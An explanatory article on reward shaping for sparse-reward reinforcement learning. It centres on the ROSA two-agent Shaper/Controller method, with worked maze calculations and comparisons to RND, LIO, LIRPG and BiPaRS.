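# Reward shaping by a second learning agent in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

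## What are sparse rewards, and why add rewards to them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Rewards are sparse when almost every action earns zero, as in a game that gives a reward only for finishing a level. The agent then has very little information about which actions help. A common remedy is reward shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards during training on top of those that define the task.

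In classical shaping, people write the extra rewards by hand. In some newer schemes, a second learner sets them while the first is still training. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) describe one such scheme, ROSA (Reinforcement Learning Optimising Shaping Algorithm), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*. One agent, the Controller, acts in the environment and learns the task, and a second, the Shaper, sets the Controller's extra rewards. An agent that trains on extra rewards may pursue them instead of the task, so the main question about any such scheme is whether it preserves the original objective.

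### A maze with one reward

For example, an agent might start 20 moves from the goal in a grid maze whose open squares form a single winding corridor. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Moving onto the goal square earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every other move earns 0. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses the same rule for goal-reaching tasks in general, giving a reward of 1 if the next state is in the goal set and 0 otherwise.

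The maze is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It has a set of states (here the squares), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward given by R is called the environment reward. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

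The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value function is the return that a policy earns on average from a given state:

v(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

This quantity is the true return when the sum includes only environment rewards. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. An agent that takes 40 moves gets about 0.68, and one that never arrives gets 0.

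This single reward specifies the task completely. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) analyses value iteration, a method for a planner that already has the map. The planner sets every value to zero, then makes repeated sweeps over the map, recomputing each square's value from those of its neighbours. Values spread outward from the goal by one square per sweep, and a square d moves away ends up with the value γ^(d−1) times the goal reward. After 20 sweeps the start square has its value, and an agent that always steps to the neighbour with the highest value takes the shortest route. But a reinforcement learner has no map, so it has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything from the reward.

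### Why random exploration seldom finds the goal

An untrained agent picks its actions more or less at random. The chance that 20 random actions follow the shortest route is one in 4²⁰, about one in a trillion, but the agent can also reach the goal by a longer route. In the corridor, one action in four leads forward, one leads back, and two run into walls. After 50 moves, the agent's typical displacement is √(50 × ½) = 5 squares. If training restarts the agent after every 50 moves, the goal is four standard deviations away, and the agent reaches it in about one run out of 13,000. Without the time limit, it would need 840 moves on average, a number that grows with the square of the corridor's length.

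Rewards can be much sparser in video games. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must fetch a key and leave a room full of hazards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent gets the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

How much can a learner extract from such experience? ROSA trains all its policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO is a policy-gradient method: it treats the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ and moves them in the direction that raises the expected return. It first runs the current policy for a batch of moves. For each action it then estimates the advantage, Â, which is how much better things went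 than the policy usually manages from that state. The update follows the average of

∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ,

which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The advantage estimates come from one-step differences,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V is a learned estimate of the value function. PPO's own contribution is a clip. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction (20% in the setting that did best in the authors' tests), the objective offers no gain for pushing it further the same way. PPO can therefore reuse a batch for several updates without wrecking the policy.

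When PPO trains in the maze, every rₜ is 0 in a run that misses the goal, and V soon learns to predict 0 everywhere. Every δₜ and every advantage is then 0, and so is the gradient. A batch of 100 runs has less than a 1% chance of containing a success. Before V has settled, its errors produce updates, but these carry no information about the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes training in this regime as a random walk through parameter space. Many versions of PPO also include a small bonus for keeping the policy random, but in the maze this only keeps the agent moving at random for longer.

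Sparse rewards can also make the policy gradient tiny. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the parameters are the action probabilities. The derivative for an action in a state is proportional to how often the policy visits the state multiplied by the return it earns after taking that action there. This product is tiny near the start of the maze, which the agent visits often but where it earns almost nothing afterwards, and near the goal, where it would earn a good deal but almost never goes.

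Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove a general bound. If the probability of a positive reward is at most ε, if no reward exceeds R_max, and if the size of ∇ log π never exceeds κ, then the gradient is no larger than

ε · R_max · κ / (1 − γ),

and it vanishes as ε goes to zero. Their assumption covers every policy, including the best one, which is more than the maze satisfies: a trained agent reaches the goal every time. For the untrained agent a similar bound is easy to get directly. Its average update cannot exceed the chance of success times the number of moves times κ, which comes to about 0.004κ.

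Plain PPO can still learn some sparse-reward tasks. Cho and Tran ran it on nine sparse-reward navigation and reaching tasks, where it did moderately well but clearly worse than their own method. In the 2018 tests by Burda and colleagues, it averaged 2,497 points on Montezuma's Revenge but scored 0 on two other games, Pitfall! and Venture. Its performance depends on how often it reaches a first success by chance, which depends on the distance to the reward and the length of a run.

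### Shaping rewards and exploration bonuses

A shaping reward, F, is extra reward that the agent receives during training to help it learn the task faster. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Bahrpeyma (2026) explains that the agent trains on R + F but is still evaluated on R alone. In the maze, a designer could give the agent a small reward for each square it advances along the corridor, but only if the designer already knows the way.

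An exploration bonus needs no such knowledge, because it pays for reaching states that are new or rarely visited. Burda and colleagues write the combined reward at time t as eₜ + iₜ, the environment reward plus the bonus. The simplest bonus keeps a count of visits to each state and shrinks as the count grows. Earlier work used 1/n(s) and 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to s. Mguni and colleagues use

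L(s) = 1 / (Count(s) + 1),

which is 1 for a square the agent has never visited and 0.01 for one it has visited 99 times. In the maze the squares near the start soon pay next to nothing, while those further along still pay well. The rewards now differ from square to square, so the gradient is no longer zero, and it favours moves down the corridor long before the agent has seen the goal.

Counting breaks down when states are screen images, since the agent will see most exact images at most once. Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, replaces the count with a prediction error. It uses two neural networks that both turn a state into a list of numbers. The target network, h, has random weights that never change. The predictor network, ĥ, trains on the states the agent visits and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared distance between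 the two outputs:

L(s) = ‖ĥ(s) − h(s)‖².

The predictor's error is small on states like those the agent has often met, because it has trained on many of them, and large on unfamiliar states. The target's outputs have no meaning in themselves; they only give the predictor something that it needs training to match. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

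Adding RND to PPO raised the mean score on Montezuma's Revenge from 2,497 to 8,152, against a human average of 4,753, and on Venture from 0 to 1,859. On Pitfall!, neither version found any positive reward. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that RND's bonus is uneven across states at the start of training, before the agent has any experience to justify the differences, and inconsistent again after long training. Its proposed fix, DRND, distils a random distribution of targets instead of one fixed network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses the same fault by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution.

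Even with such repairs, bonuses don't always help. When Cho and Tran added DRND to PPO, it barely improved performance in their three discrete mazes, and the agent failed to learn a reaching task at all. They blame the addition itself, because the agent has trouble telling from a sum of two rewards which actions served the task when one of the rewards keeps changing. DRND was a baseline for their own method, so the comparison may not show it at its best, but their objection applies to any scheme that trains an agent on R + F. ROSA uses both the count bonus and RND, but gives them to the Shaper rather than directly to the Controller.

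### Two demands on shaping

Mguni and colleagues set two conditions that a shaping reward should meet. Let πₘ be the agent's policy after m updates without shaping, and π̃ₘ its policy after m updates with shaping. Let ṽ be the value function that counts R + F, while v counts R alone. For every state s:

- C.1: v(π̃ₘ, s) ≥ v(πₘ, s) for every m ≥ N, where N is some finite number.
- C.2: the policies that maximise ṽ(π, s) are exactly those that maximise v(π, s).

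C.1 requires that, from some point in training onwards, the policy trained with shaped rewards earns at least as much true return as the policy trained without them. C.2 requires that adding the shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. C.2 is a condition on the problem rather than the learner, so it does not depend on the learning algorithm or on whether that algorithm ever finds an optimal policy.

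Either condition can hold while the other fails. Suppose the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.005 for every time step it spends on the maze's start square. Staying there forever is worth 0.5 in discounted reward, and leaving at once for the goal is worth about 0.83, so the best policy is still to leave and C.2 holds. But an untrained agent has never seen the goal, so the only reward it receives is for staying on the start square, and it may well learn to stay there. C.1 then fails if an unshaped agent eventually reaches the goal by chance and learns from it.

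In the opposite case, a side pocket next to the corridor holds a one-time shaping reward large enough to justify a two-move detour. The best policy for R + F now visits the pocket on its way to the goal and earns a true return of 0.81 instead of 0.83, so C.2 fails. But C.1 still holds by a wide margin if the shaped agent learns this route and the unshaped one never finds the goal.

C.1 also doesn't require shaping to make learning more efficient, although Mguni and colleagues present it that way. The inequality allows equality, and N can be arbitrarily large. If both agents reach an optimal policy after finitely many updates, C.1 holds even if the shaped agent took ten times as long. Mguni and colleagues explain in a footnote that they don't require a strict improvement because some tasks are so easy that shaping can't help.

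### The environment reward and what the designer wants

Both conditions take the environment reward as the standard, but that reward is only a statement of what somebody wants. Suppose the maze is a warehouse and the agent is a cart that should deliver a parcel intact. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal square, a cart that shakes the parcel to pieces on the way still earns the full true return. A shaping reward that meets C.1 and C.2 may only teach the cart to do this sooner. If the designer adds a penalty for rough handling and it changes which route is best, the penalty violates C.2. It is then a correction to the task and belongs in R.

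The intended objective is what the designer wants achieved. Bahrpeyma notes that in many practical tasks the available reward is an imperfect proxy for this objective, and gives the example of reward models that developers train on human preference comparisons. These models reduce a whole response to one number, which a learner may exploit. Whether shaping preserves the environment reward is therefore a narrower question than whether it preserves the intended objective, and C.1 and C.2 address only the narrower question.

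Writing the shaping reward F by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, and Mguni and colleagues point out that a poor choice can leave the agent worse off than no shaping. A fixed F also doesn't change as the agent learns, so guidance that helped early in training may be of little use later. Both problems have led researchers to develop methods that learn F during training.

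## How does a second agent decide which states receive extra reward?

In ROSA, the Shaper observes each state the Controller reaches and chooses whether to add a shaping reward there and how large to make it. Both agents start untrained and learn from the same experience, so the shaping can change as the Controller improves.

### A game in which only the Controller moves

Mguni and colleagues model this as a two-player Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to two agents that act at the same time. Each agent has its own actions, reward function and objective. In most such games the next state depends on both agents' actions, but in ROSA the transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), contains only the current state and the Controller's action, so the Shaper can influence the Controller only through rewards. For example, if the Controller steps right in a maze, it lands on the same square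 whatever the Shaper does.

The Shaper makes its choices with two policies:

- The switching policy, g2(s), outputs 1 to turn shaping on in state s and 0 to leave it off.
- The magnitude policy, π2, picks a number, a2, when shaping is on. The designer fixes the set of available numbers beforehand, for example the integers from 1 to K.

The 2 in these symbols marks the second agent and is not a power.

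At each time step, both agents observe the state, and the Controller picks an action from its own policy, π. The Shaper evaluates g2, which outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 0, the Controller receives only the environment reward. If the output is 1, the Shaper draws a number from π2, and the Controller receives the environment reward plus a shaping reward. The environment then moves to its next state.

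### From a number to a reward

The Controller doesn't receive a2 itself. Its shaping reward at time t is

F(t) = a2(t) − a2(t−1)/γ,

which is the Shaper's present number minus a slightly enlarged copy of its previous one. If the Shaper simply paid out a2, the Controller might do best by pacing back and forth over a square where the Shaper pays well. The subtraction takes back at each step what the Controller gained at the step before. Dividing by γ makes the repayment exact, because a reward that comes one step later counts for less by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.95, a payment of 0.20 now leads to a charge of about 0.21 at the next step, and the two have the same discounted value.

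When shaping runs for several steps in a row, each number enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero if the numbers at the two ends are zero. Mguni and colleagues ensure this by setting a2 to zero whenever the switch changes position, and their proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged relies on this condition. A completed stretch of shaping therefore moves reward from later steps to earlier ones without changing the Controller's discounted total. This can make a large difference to a learner that hasn't yet learned what rewards come later.

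### When shaping starts and stops

The Controller tries to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + F(t) · I(t) ) ],

where I(t) is an on/off indicator, equal to 1 while shaping is active and 0 otherwise. With I(t) = 0 throughout, this is the ordinary true return. Since the rewards to come depend on whether shaping is already on, Mguni and colleagues define the value of a state together with the position of the switch.

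The Shaper controls only the start of a stretch of shaping. Once shaping is active, it ends at each subsequent state with probability p, whatever either agent does, so the Shaper does not need to learn when to stop. A stretch lasts 1/p steps on average. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Switching Controls* (2021), the preprint version of the same work, gives values of p from 0.5 to 0.95 in its appendix, which correspond to average stretches of 2 down to about 1.05 steps.

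The published definitions are not fully consistent. In the step-by-step summary of the game, g2 makes a new decision at every step, so the random rule has no effect. The two agree if g2 decides only while shaping is off and the random rule applies only while it is on. The switching times, written τ1, τ2 and so on, are also numbered inconsistently. In the example given by Mguni and colleagues, shaping turns on at τ1 = 5 and off at τ2 = 7. Elsewhere they call the odd-numbered times terminations, but the Shaper's cost makes sense only if those times are starts, as in the example.

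The zeros at the ends of each stretch are a more consequential oddity. A stretch that starts at one step and ends at the next has a2 = 0 at both, so it contains no shaping reward. This happens with probability p, so the rule, taken literally, would leave half of all stretches without shaping reward at p = 0.5 and 95% of them at p = 0.95.

### What the Shaper is trying to maximise

The Shaper has an objective of its own:

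E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + F(t) · I(t) − C(t) + L(sₜ) ) ].

The switching cost, C(t), equals a fixed amount, c, at each step where the Shaper turns shaping on, and zero at every other step. Mguni and colleagues use c = 1 in their published formula.

The Shaper receives the environment reward, R, so it earns more when the Controller does well at the task. It also receives the Controller's shaping reward, F(t) · I(t). If this term were subtracted from the Shaper's reward instead, the two agents would be partly in competition, and the Shaper would have an incentive to give less shaping reward. But the Shaper can't gain much by giving more, because the shaping rewards cancel over a completed stretch.

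The last term, L, is the exploration bonus from the count or from RND. Without it, the Shaper would have as little to learn from early in training as the Controller. Mguni and colleagues keep the bonus out of the Controller's objective because an agent that receives it directly can seek novel states even when they don't help with the task.

### One episode in a maze with two goals

One of the preprint's experiments uses a maze with two goals, worth 0.5 and 1. A smaller version, a straight corridor, shows how the terms add up. The Controller starts on square 0. A goal worth 0.5 lies two moves to the left, and a goal worth 1 lies six moves to the right. Reaching either goal ends the episode.

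With γ = 0.95, the near goal gives a true return of 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48. The far goal gives 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so it is the better choice. But a Controller that moves at random will usually find the near goal first. PPO then makes the moves that led there more likely, so the Controller has fewer and fewer chances to discover the far goal.

Suppose that in one episode the Controller walks right to the far goal, standing on square t at time t. The Shaper turns shaping on at square 1, and the stretch ends at random at square 4. With p = 0.5, one stretch in eight lasts exactly this long. The magnitude policy outputs 0.20 on square 2 and 0.40 on square 3, and the value is zero on squares 1 and 4 because they are the ends of the stretch. The switching cost is 0.10. The bonus is 1/(Count(s) + 1), where Count(s), the number of times the Controller has already visited square s, is 99, 49,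 19, 9, 4 and 1 for squares 0 to 5.

| Time and square | Environment reward | a2 | Shaping reward | Controller receives | Switching cost | Bonus L | Shaper receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
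| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

On square 3 the shaping reward is 0.40 − 0.20/0.95, or about 0.19. On square 4 it is 0 − 0.40/0.95, or about −0.42. Discounted to the start of the episode, the three shaping rewards are 0.18, 0.16 and −0.34, which add up to zero, so the Controller's total is 0.77, equal to the true return of the route.

The table includes the deduction of 0.42 on the step where the stretch ends. Under the strict definition, I(t) has already returned to 0 at that step, so the Controller would keep 0.34 of extra reward that should have been cancelled. The extra reward cancels only if the last deduction is applied, so the definition of I(t) is presumably meant to include it.

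The Shaper's discounted total for the episode is about 1.39. It would have received only about 0.49 if the Controller had gone to the near goal with shaping off, having visited both squares on that route 99 times before. The Shaper therefore has an incentive to steer the Controller right. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from the bonus, which contributes 0.71 to the longer route. The bonus fades after many visits to the right-hand side, but the difference in environment reward remains.

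### The training loop

The preprint's appendix sets out ROSA as an algorithm that alternates between collecting experience and updating the networks:

1. The current policies run for a batch of steps, called a rollout. The published settings use rollouts of 128 steps. At each step the Controller acts and the environment returns a reward and a next state.
2. The switching policy decides whether to shape. If it does, the magnitude policy supplies the numbers, and the algorithm computes the shaping reward.
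3. The algorithm forms the Controller's reward, which is R + F where shaping is on and R alone where it is off.
4. RND's predictor network trains on the states in the rollout and supplies the bonus L.
5. PPO updates the switching policy and the magnitude policy, using the Shaper's reward.
6. PPO updates the Controller's policy, using the Controller's reward.

The next rollout begins with all three policies slightly changed. The Controller could use any other reinforcement learning method in place of PPO, since the Shaper affects it only by changing its rewards.

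The algorithm's formula for the shaping reward, γ·a2(t+1) − a2(t), differs from the one in the objective because it gives the reward one step earlier. It equals γ·F(t+1), and the factor of γ makes up for the earlier arrival. In the maze, the Controller would receive 0.19, 0.18 and −0.40 at times 1, 2 and 3, with the same discounted values as before.

The algorithm's version of the extra reward is easier to learn from because it comes with the move itself. In the objective's version, F(t) depends on the Controller's current and previous states, so the reward for a good move comes only after the Controller has chosen its next one.

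Suppose the Controller has so far learned only about the near goal, and its value estimate V is correct for a policy that always goes there. V is then about 0.451 on square 1 and 0.429 on square 2. Without shaping, a step right from square 1 gives the one-step difference

0 + 0.95 × 0.429 − 0.451 = −0.044,

so PPO treats it as a mistake. The shaping reward of 0.19 turns this into +0.146. A step left still gives 0, as long as the Shaper's number for square 0 is 0. Going on these one-step differences, PPO now makes the step right more likely, even though the Controller may never have seen the far goal. The later charge of 0.40 pulls the other way once it works its way back into the value estimates, so the push doesn't last. It only has to last long enough for the Controller to reach the far goal a few times.

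It is less clear how the Shaper learns to give such a push. In the six-move episode, the Shaper would have earned about 1.48 by leaving shaping off, because the Controller would have taken the same route and the Shaper would have avoided the switching cost. The Shaper benefits only in later rollouts, after an update has made the Controller more likely to go right. But PPO evaluates an action using the rewards that follow it within the same rollout. The Controller's policy is fixed during a rollout and takes no input from the Shaper, so turning shaping on doesn't affect which squares the Controller visits next. On average, the environment reward and the bonus therefore give the Shaper no information about whether to turn shaping on, and only the shaping reward and the switching cost depend on its choice.

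If the shaping rewards also cancel exactly over every stretch, the Shaper's best response to any fixed Controller is to never turn shaping on. Mguni and colleagues expect the Shaper's objective to make it guide the Controller towards better routes, and this may well happen as the two agents' learning interacts. But the objective doesn't by itself reward the Shaper for teaching the Controller, and the PPO updates give it no direct credit for doing so.

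### Does the switch make the Shaper's problem smaller?

The Shaper must learn quickly for its rewards to help the Controller while the Controller is still learning. Mguni and colleagues argue that it can, because its problem is smaller than the Controller's. The Controller must choose among |A| actions in each of |S| states, which gives |S| × |A| combinations. The switching policy chooses between only two options in each state. The magnitude policy has more options, but it has to learn good numbers only for the states where the switching policy turns shaping on.

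Suppose a task has 1,000 states and the Shaper can choose among 10 numbers. A Shaper that shapes everywhere has 10,000 combinations of state and number to compare. If it instead uses a switch and turns shaping on in 100 states, it has 2,000 combinations for the switch (on or off in each state) and 1,000 for the numbers. In their experiments, Mguni and colleagues gave the Shaper only one number, which leaves just the 2,000 combinations for the switch. A Controller with four actions has 4,000 combinations to compare, and one with 18 actions has 18,000.

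When the Shaper has only a single value, v, to add, it can guide the Controller only through the difference between states where shaping is switched on and states where it is off. If the Shaper kept shaping on everywhere, the extra reward would be v − v/γ at every step. This is the same small negative amount in every state, so the Controller couldn't use it to learn where to go.

This count makes it plausible that the Shaper learns faster, but doesn't prove it. The switching policy still has to learn which of the 1,000 states matter. The count also treats each state as a separate entry in a table, whereas ROSA uses neural networks, which apply what they learn in one state to similar ones. The number of combinations is therefore only a rough guide to how much experience they need. The Shaper's problem also keeps changing, because the best place for a shaping reward depends on what the Controller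 has already learned. For example, a reward that draws the Controller past square 1 is useful while the Controller still tends to go to the near goal, but is no longer needed once it reliably goes right.

### What the switching cost discourages

Without a switching cost, the Shaper would lose nothing by turning shaping on in every state. It would then have to learn good extra rewards for all of them, and the switch would no longer reduce how much it has to learn. The fixed switching cost, c, is meant to make the Shaper turn shaping on only where it expects to gain more than c by drawing the Controller to certain states.

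The Shaper incurs the charge once per activation, however long the stretch lasts. It can't prolong a stretch to avoid further charges, because chance determines when the stretch ends. The charge averages p × c per active step. With c = 0.10, that is 0.05 at p = 0.5 and almost the full charge at p = 0.95. To keep shaping on along a long corridor, the Shaper has to incur the charge repeatedly.

The size of c has to suit the rewards in the task. If c is close to zero, the Shaper has little reason to be selective. If it is very high, the Shaper does best to leave shaping off, and the Controller learns from the environment reward alone. In the two-goal maze, a penalty of 1 for the Shaper would equal the reward for reaching the far goal, before discounting. With ROSA, the designer doesn't have to write F by hand, but still has to choose c, p, the bonus L and the set of numbers available to the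 Shaper.

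## How else can the learner that sets the rewards be trained?

PPO gives ROSA's Shaper no direct credit for teaching the Controller, because the benefit comes only after the Controller has updated its policy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, describe the same problem in a broader setting where several agents with separate interests can give rewards to one another. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward within one episode. But a reward given to another agent changes that agent's behaviour only after many learning updates, which generally span several episodes, so the giver may be unable to tell within the episode whether it helped.

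### Paying another agent to pull a lever

Yang and colleagues tested this argument in a small game called Escape Room. In the version closest to a Shaper and a Controller, the first agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if the second agent pulls a lever. The second agent loses 1 by moving to the lever and can earn nothing from the environment, so it does best to stay put unless the first agent rewards it. The highest possible combined reward is 9.

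One giver learned by ordinary policy gradient. It had an extra action that gave the recipient a fixed reward and subtracted the same amount from the giver's own reward. The two agents failed to cooperate. The giver saw the recipient's choice before deciding whether to reward it, so within the episode, the only effect on the giver was to lose that amount.

The alternative that Yang and colleagues propose is LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which learns in four steps:

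1. The agents play an episode, and the giver's incentive function pays the recipient for its actions.
2. The recipient updates its policy on everything it received.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policy.
4. The giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid out in the first.

LIO quickly reached a combined reward close to 9. A third giver used ordinary reinforcement learning but kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes. Its only reward was its average score in test episodes at the end. This also improved cooperation, though much more gradually, and with a simpler kind of recipient that learned fast. A giver can therefore learn without differentiating through the recipient's updates if its reward comes late enough to reflect what the recipient has learned.

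A Shaper trained by PPO has the same gap in its feedback as the first giver. Yang and colleagues also found it hard to set the penalty for giving rewards, because a large penalty drives the rewards to zero before either agent has learned their effects. The switching cost carries a similar risk.

But the experiment doesn't show that ROSA must fail. In a symmetric version of Escape Room, where either agent could reward the other, ordinary policy gradient sometimes succeeded, although results varied widely across 20 runs. The recipient in the asymmetric game also has to act against its own interest, so the agents can't succeed unless it is rewarded for the right actions. ROSA's Controller receives the environment reward itself, and may find the goal if shaping merely changes its current behavior. Shaping could then help even if the Shaper had learned little about where to add rewards, so good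 scores for ROSA are weak evidence that its Shaper has learned to teach.

### The optimal reward problem

The idea of judging a reward by what an agent learns from it is older than either method. Singh, Lewis and Barto posed it as the optimal reward problem in 2009, and a longer paper with Sorg followed in 2010. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, give the definition: for a particular agent in a particular environment, the optimal added reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest true return when it learns with that reward. In symbols,

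F* = argmax over F of E[ true return of the policy the agent learns from R + F ].

An agent with unlimited data, memory and computing power could do no better than to train on the environment reward. Real agents are limited, so a different reward may lead them to a better policy. The best F for such an agent may even change which policy is optimal in theory, which would break Mguni and colleagues' condition C.2 for the sake of C.1.

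The definition doesn't include a way to find F*. The original work tried every candidate in a set of reward functions, which is slow, and *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) points out that it yielded only simple rewards, such as a preference for certain objects. In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced the search with gradient ascent, but for an agent that plans with a model of its environment. The reward is an input to the planner's calculations, so they could differentiate the agent's behaviour with respect to the reward. The planner doesn't learn, so this left open how to find a good reward for an agent whose policy is changing at the same time.

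Researchers now usually treat training the reward-setting learner as bilevel optimisation. An inner learner learns a policy from the shaped reward, and an outer learner adjusts the reward so that this policy earns a high true return. Practical methods avoid solving the inner problem completely for every adjustment, because that would mean training a new Controller each time.

### Differentiating through the Controller's update

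The shortcut that Zheng and colleagues take is to look ahead by a single update. Their algorithm, LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), represents the shaping reward as a neural network, F_η(s, a), with adjustable parameters η and outputs between −1 and 1. The Controller has policy parameters θ and trains on R + λF_η, where λ is a fixed weight. After seeing action aₜ in state sₜ, it makes the policy-gradient update

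θ′ = θ + α · G · ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where α is the step size and G is the discounted sum of R + λF_η from time t onwards.

Let J(θ′) be the true return of the updated policy. It counts environment rewards only, so η can affect it only by way of θ′. The chain rule then gives the meta-gradient:

∇η J(θ′) = ∇θ′ J(θ′) · ∇η θ′.

The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the environment reward, taken at the updated policy. For the second factor, neither the old parameters θ nor the environment rewards depend on η, so both drop out when one differentiates the update:

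∇η θ′ = αλ · [ Σ γ^(i−t) ∇η F_η(sᵢ, aᵢ) ] · ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summing over i ≥ t.

Multiplying the two factors compares the direction in policy-parameter space that would raise the true return with the direction that makes aₜ more likely. The meta-gradient raises the shaping rewards that follow aₜ if the two directions broadly agree, and lowers them if the directions are opposite.

A one-move version of the two-goal maze shows the calculation. The Controller can go left for a reward of 0.5 or right for a reward of 1. Its probability of going right is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The shaping rewards for the two actions, η_L and η_R, also start at 0, and λ is 1. Both learners use exact averages instead of samples and a step size of 4, which is unrealistically large but makes the changes easy to see.

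1. **Update the Controller.** The gradient of its expected reward is p(1 − p) × (1 + η_R − 0.5 − η_L) = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. So θ′ = 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, and p rises to 0.622.
2. **Differentiate the true return.** The true return is 0.5 + 0.5p. Its derivative with respect to θ′ is 0.5 × 0.622 × 0.378, or about 0.1175.
3. **Differentiate the update.** A small increase in η_R would have raised θ′ by 4 × 0.25 = 1 times that increase. The same increase in η_L would have lowered θ′ by as much.
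4. **Update the reward.** The meta-gradient is 0.1175 for η_R and −0.1175 for η_L. With a step size of 4, the new shaping rewards are 0.47 for going right and −0.47 for going left.

The reward for going right is now 1.44 higher than the reward for going left, instead of 0.5 higher. The Controller's next update raises p to 0.86, compared with 0.73 if the shaping rewards had stayed at zero.

Computing the first factor properly requires a second episode, played with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by reusing the first episode and reweighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This may hurt performance. When Yang and colleagues tried a one-episode version of LIO with a similar correction, its results varied more and the giver earned less.

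LIRPG improved on its base algorithm in all 15 Atari games that Zheng and colleagues tried, and in four of five simulated robot tasks where the environment reward arrived only every 20 steps. In three of the robot tasks, a Controller trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on the sum of the learned and environment rewards, so the learned reward had evidently captured much of the environment reward's information about the task.

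Rewards every 20 steps are still frequent compared with those in the 20-move maze. If no run in a batch reaches the goal, every environment reward is 0, so the estimate of ∇θ′ J(θ′) is 0 and the meta-gradient is too. LIRPG then has no information about how to change its shaping rewards, however well it can trace their effects.

The one-update horizon is another limit, because a reward that helps only after a hundred updates may get no credit. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* extends the meta-gradient approach to rewards that account for an agent's whole lifetime of learning, and Yang and colleagues suggest differentiating through a sequence of the recipient's updates. Both require the outer learner to track a reward's effects through more updates.

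### Learning how much weight to give a reward someone has written

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, use bilevel optimisation for a narrower job. A designer has already written a shaping function, f, which may be partly or wholly wrong. Their method, BiPaRS (bilevel optimisation of parameterized reward shaping), learns a weight for it, and the Controller trains on

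R(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) · f(s, a).

The weight z_φ is a neural network with parameters φ. It can differ from one state and action to another, and it can be negative, which turns a penalty into a reward. The outer learner adjusts φ to raise the true return. To do this it needs to know how φ affects the policy, and Hu and colleagues offer three approximations:

- **Explicit mapping** gives the weight to the policy as an extra input. The policy can then react to the weight directly, and the derivative passes through that input.
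- **Meta-gradient learning** differentiates through the Controller's latest update, much as LIRPG does. It collects a fresh batch of experience with the updated policy.
- **Incremental meta-gradient learning** also carries forward the derivative from earlier updates, because the old policy parameters were themselves the product of earlier weights.

The three methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Let n be the number of policy parameters, m the number of parameters in the weight function, and N the number of samples in a batch. According to Hu and colleagues, explicit mapping takes on the order of m operations, meta-gradient learning N(n + m), and the incremental version Nn³. If each network has 10,000 parameters, meta-gradient learning needs about 20,000 operations per sample and the incremental version a trillion. The incremental version needs the Hessian, the table of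 second derivatives of the policy. Hu and colleagues suggest approximating the Hessian, leaving out the term that contains it, or using a small policy. Avoiding the Hessian is still a research topic. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to do this for bilevel problems and names reward shaping as one application.

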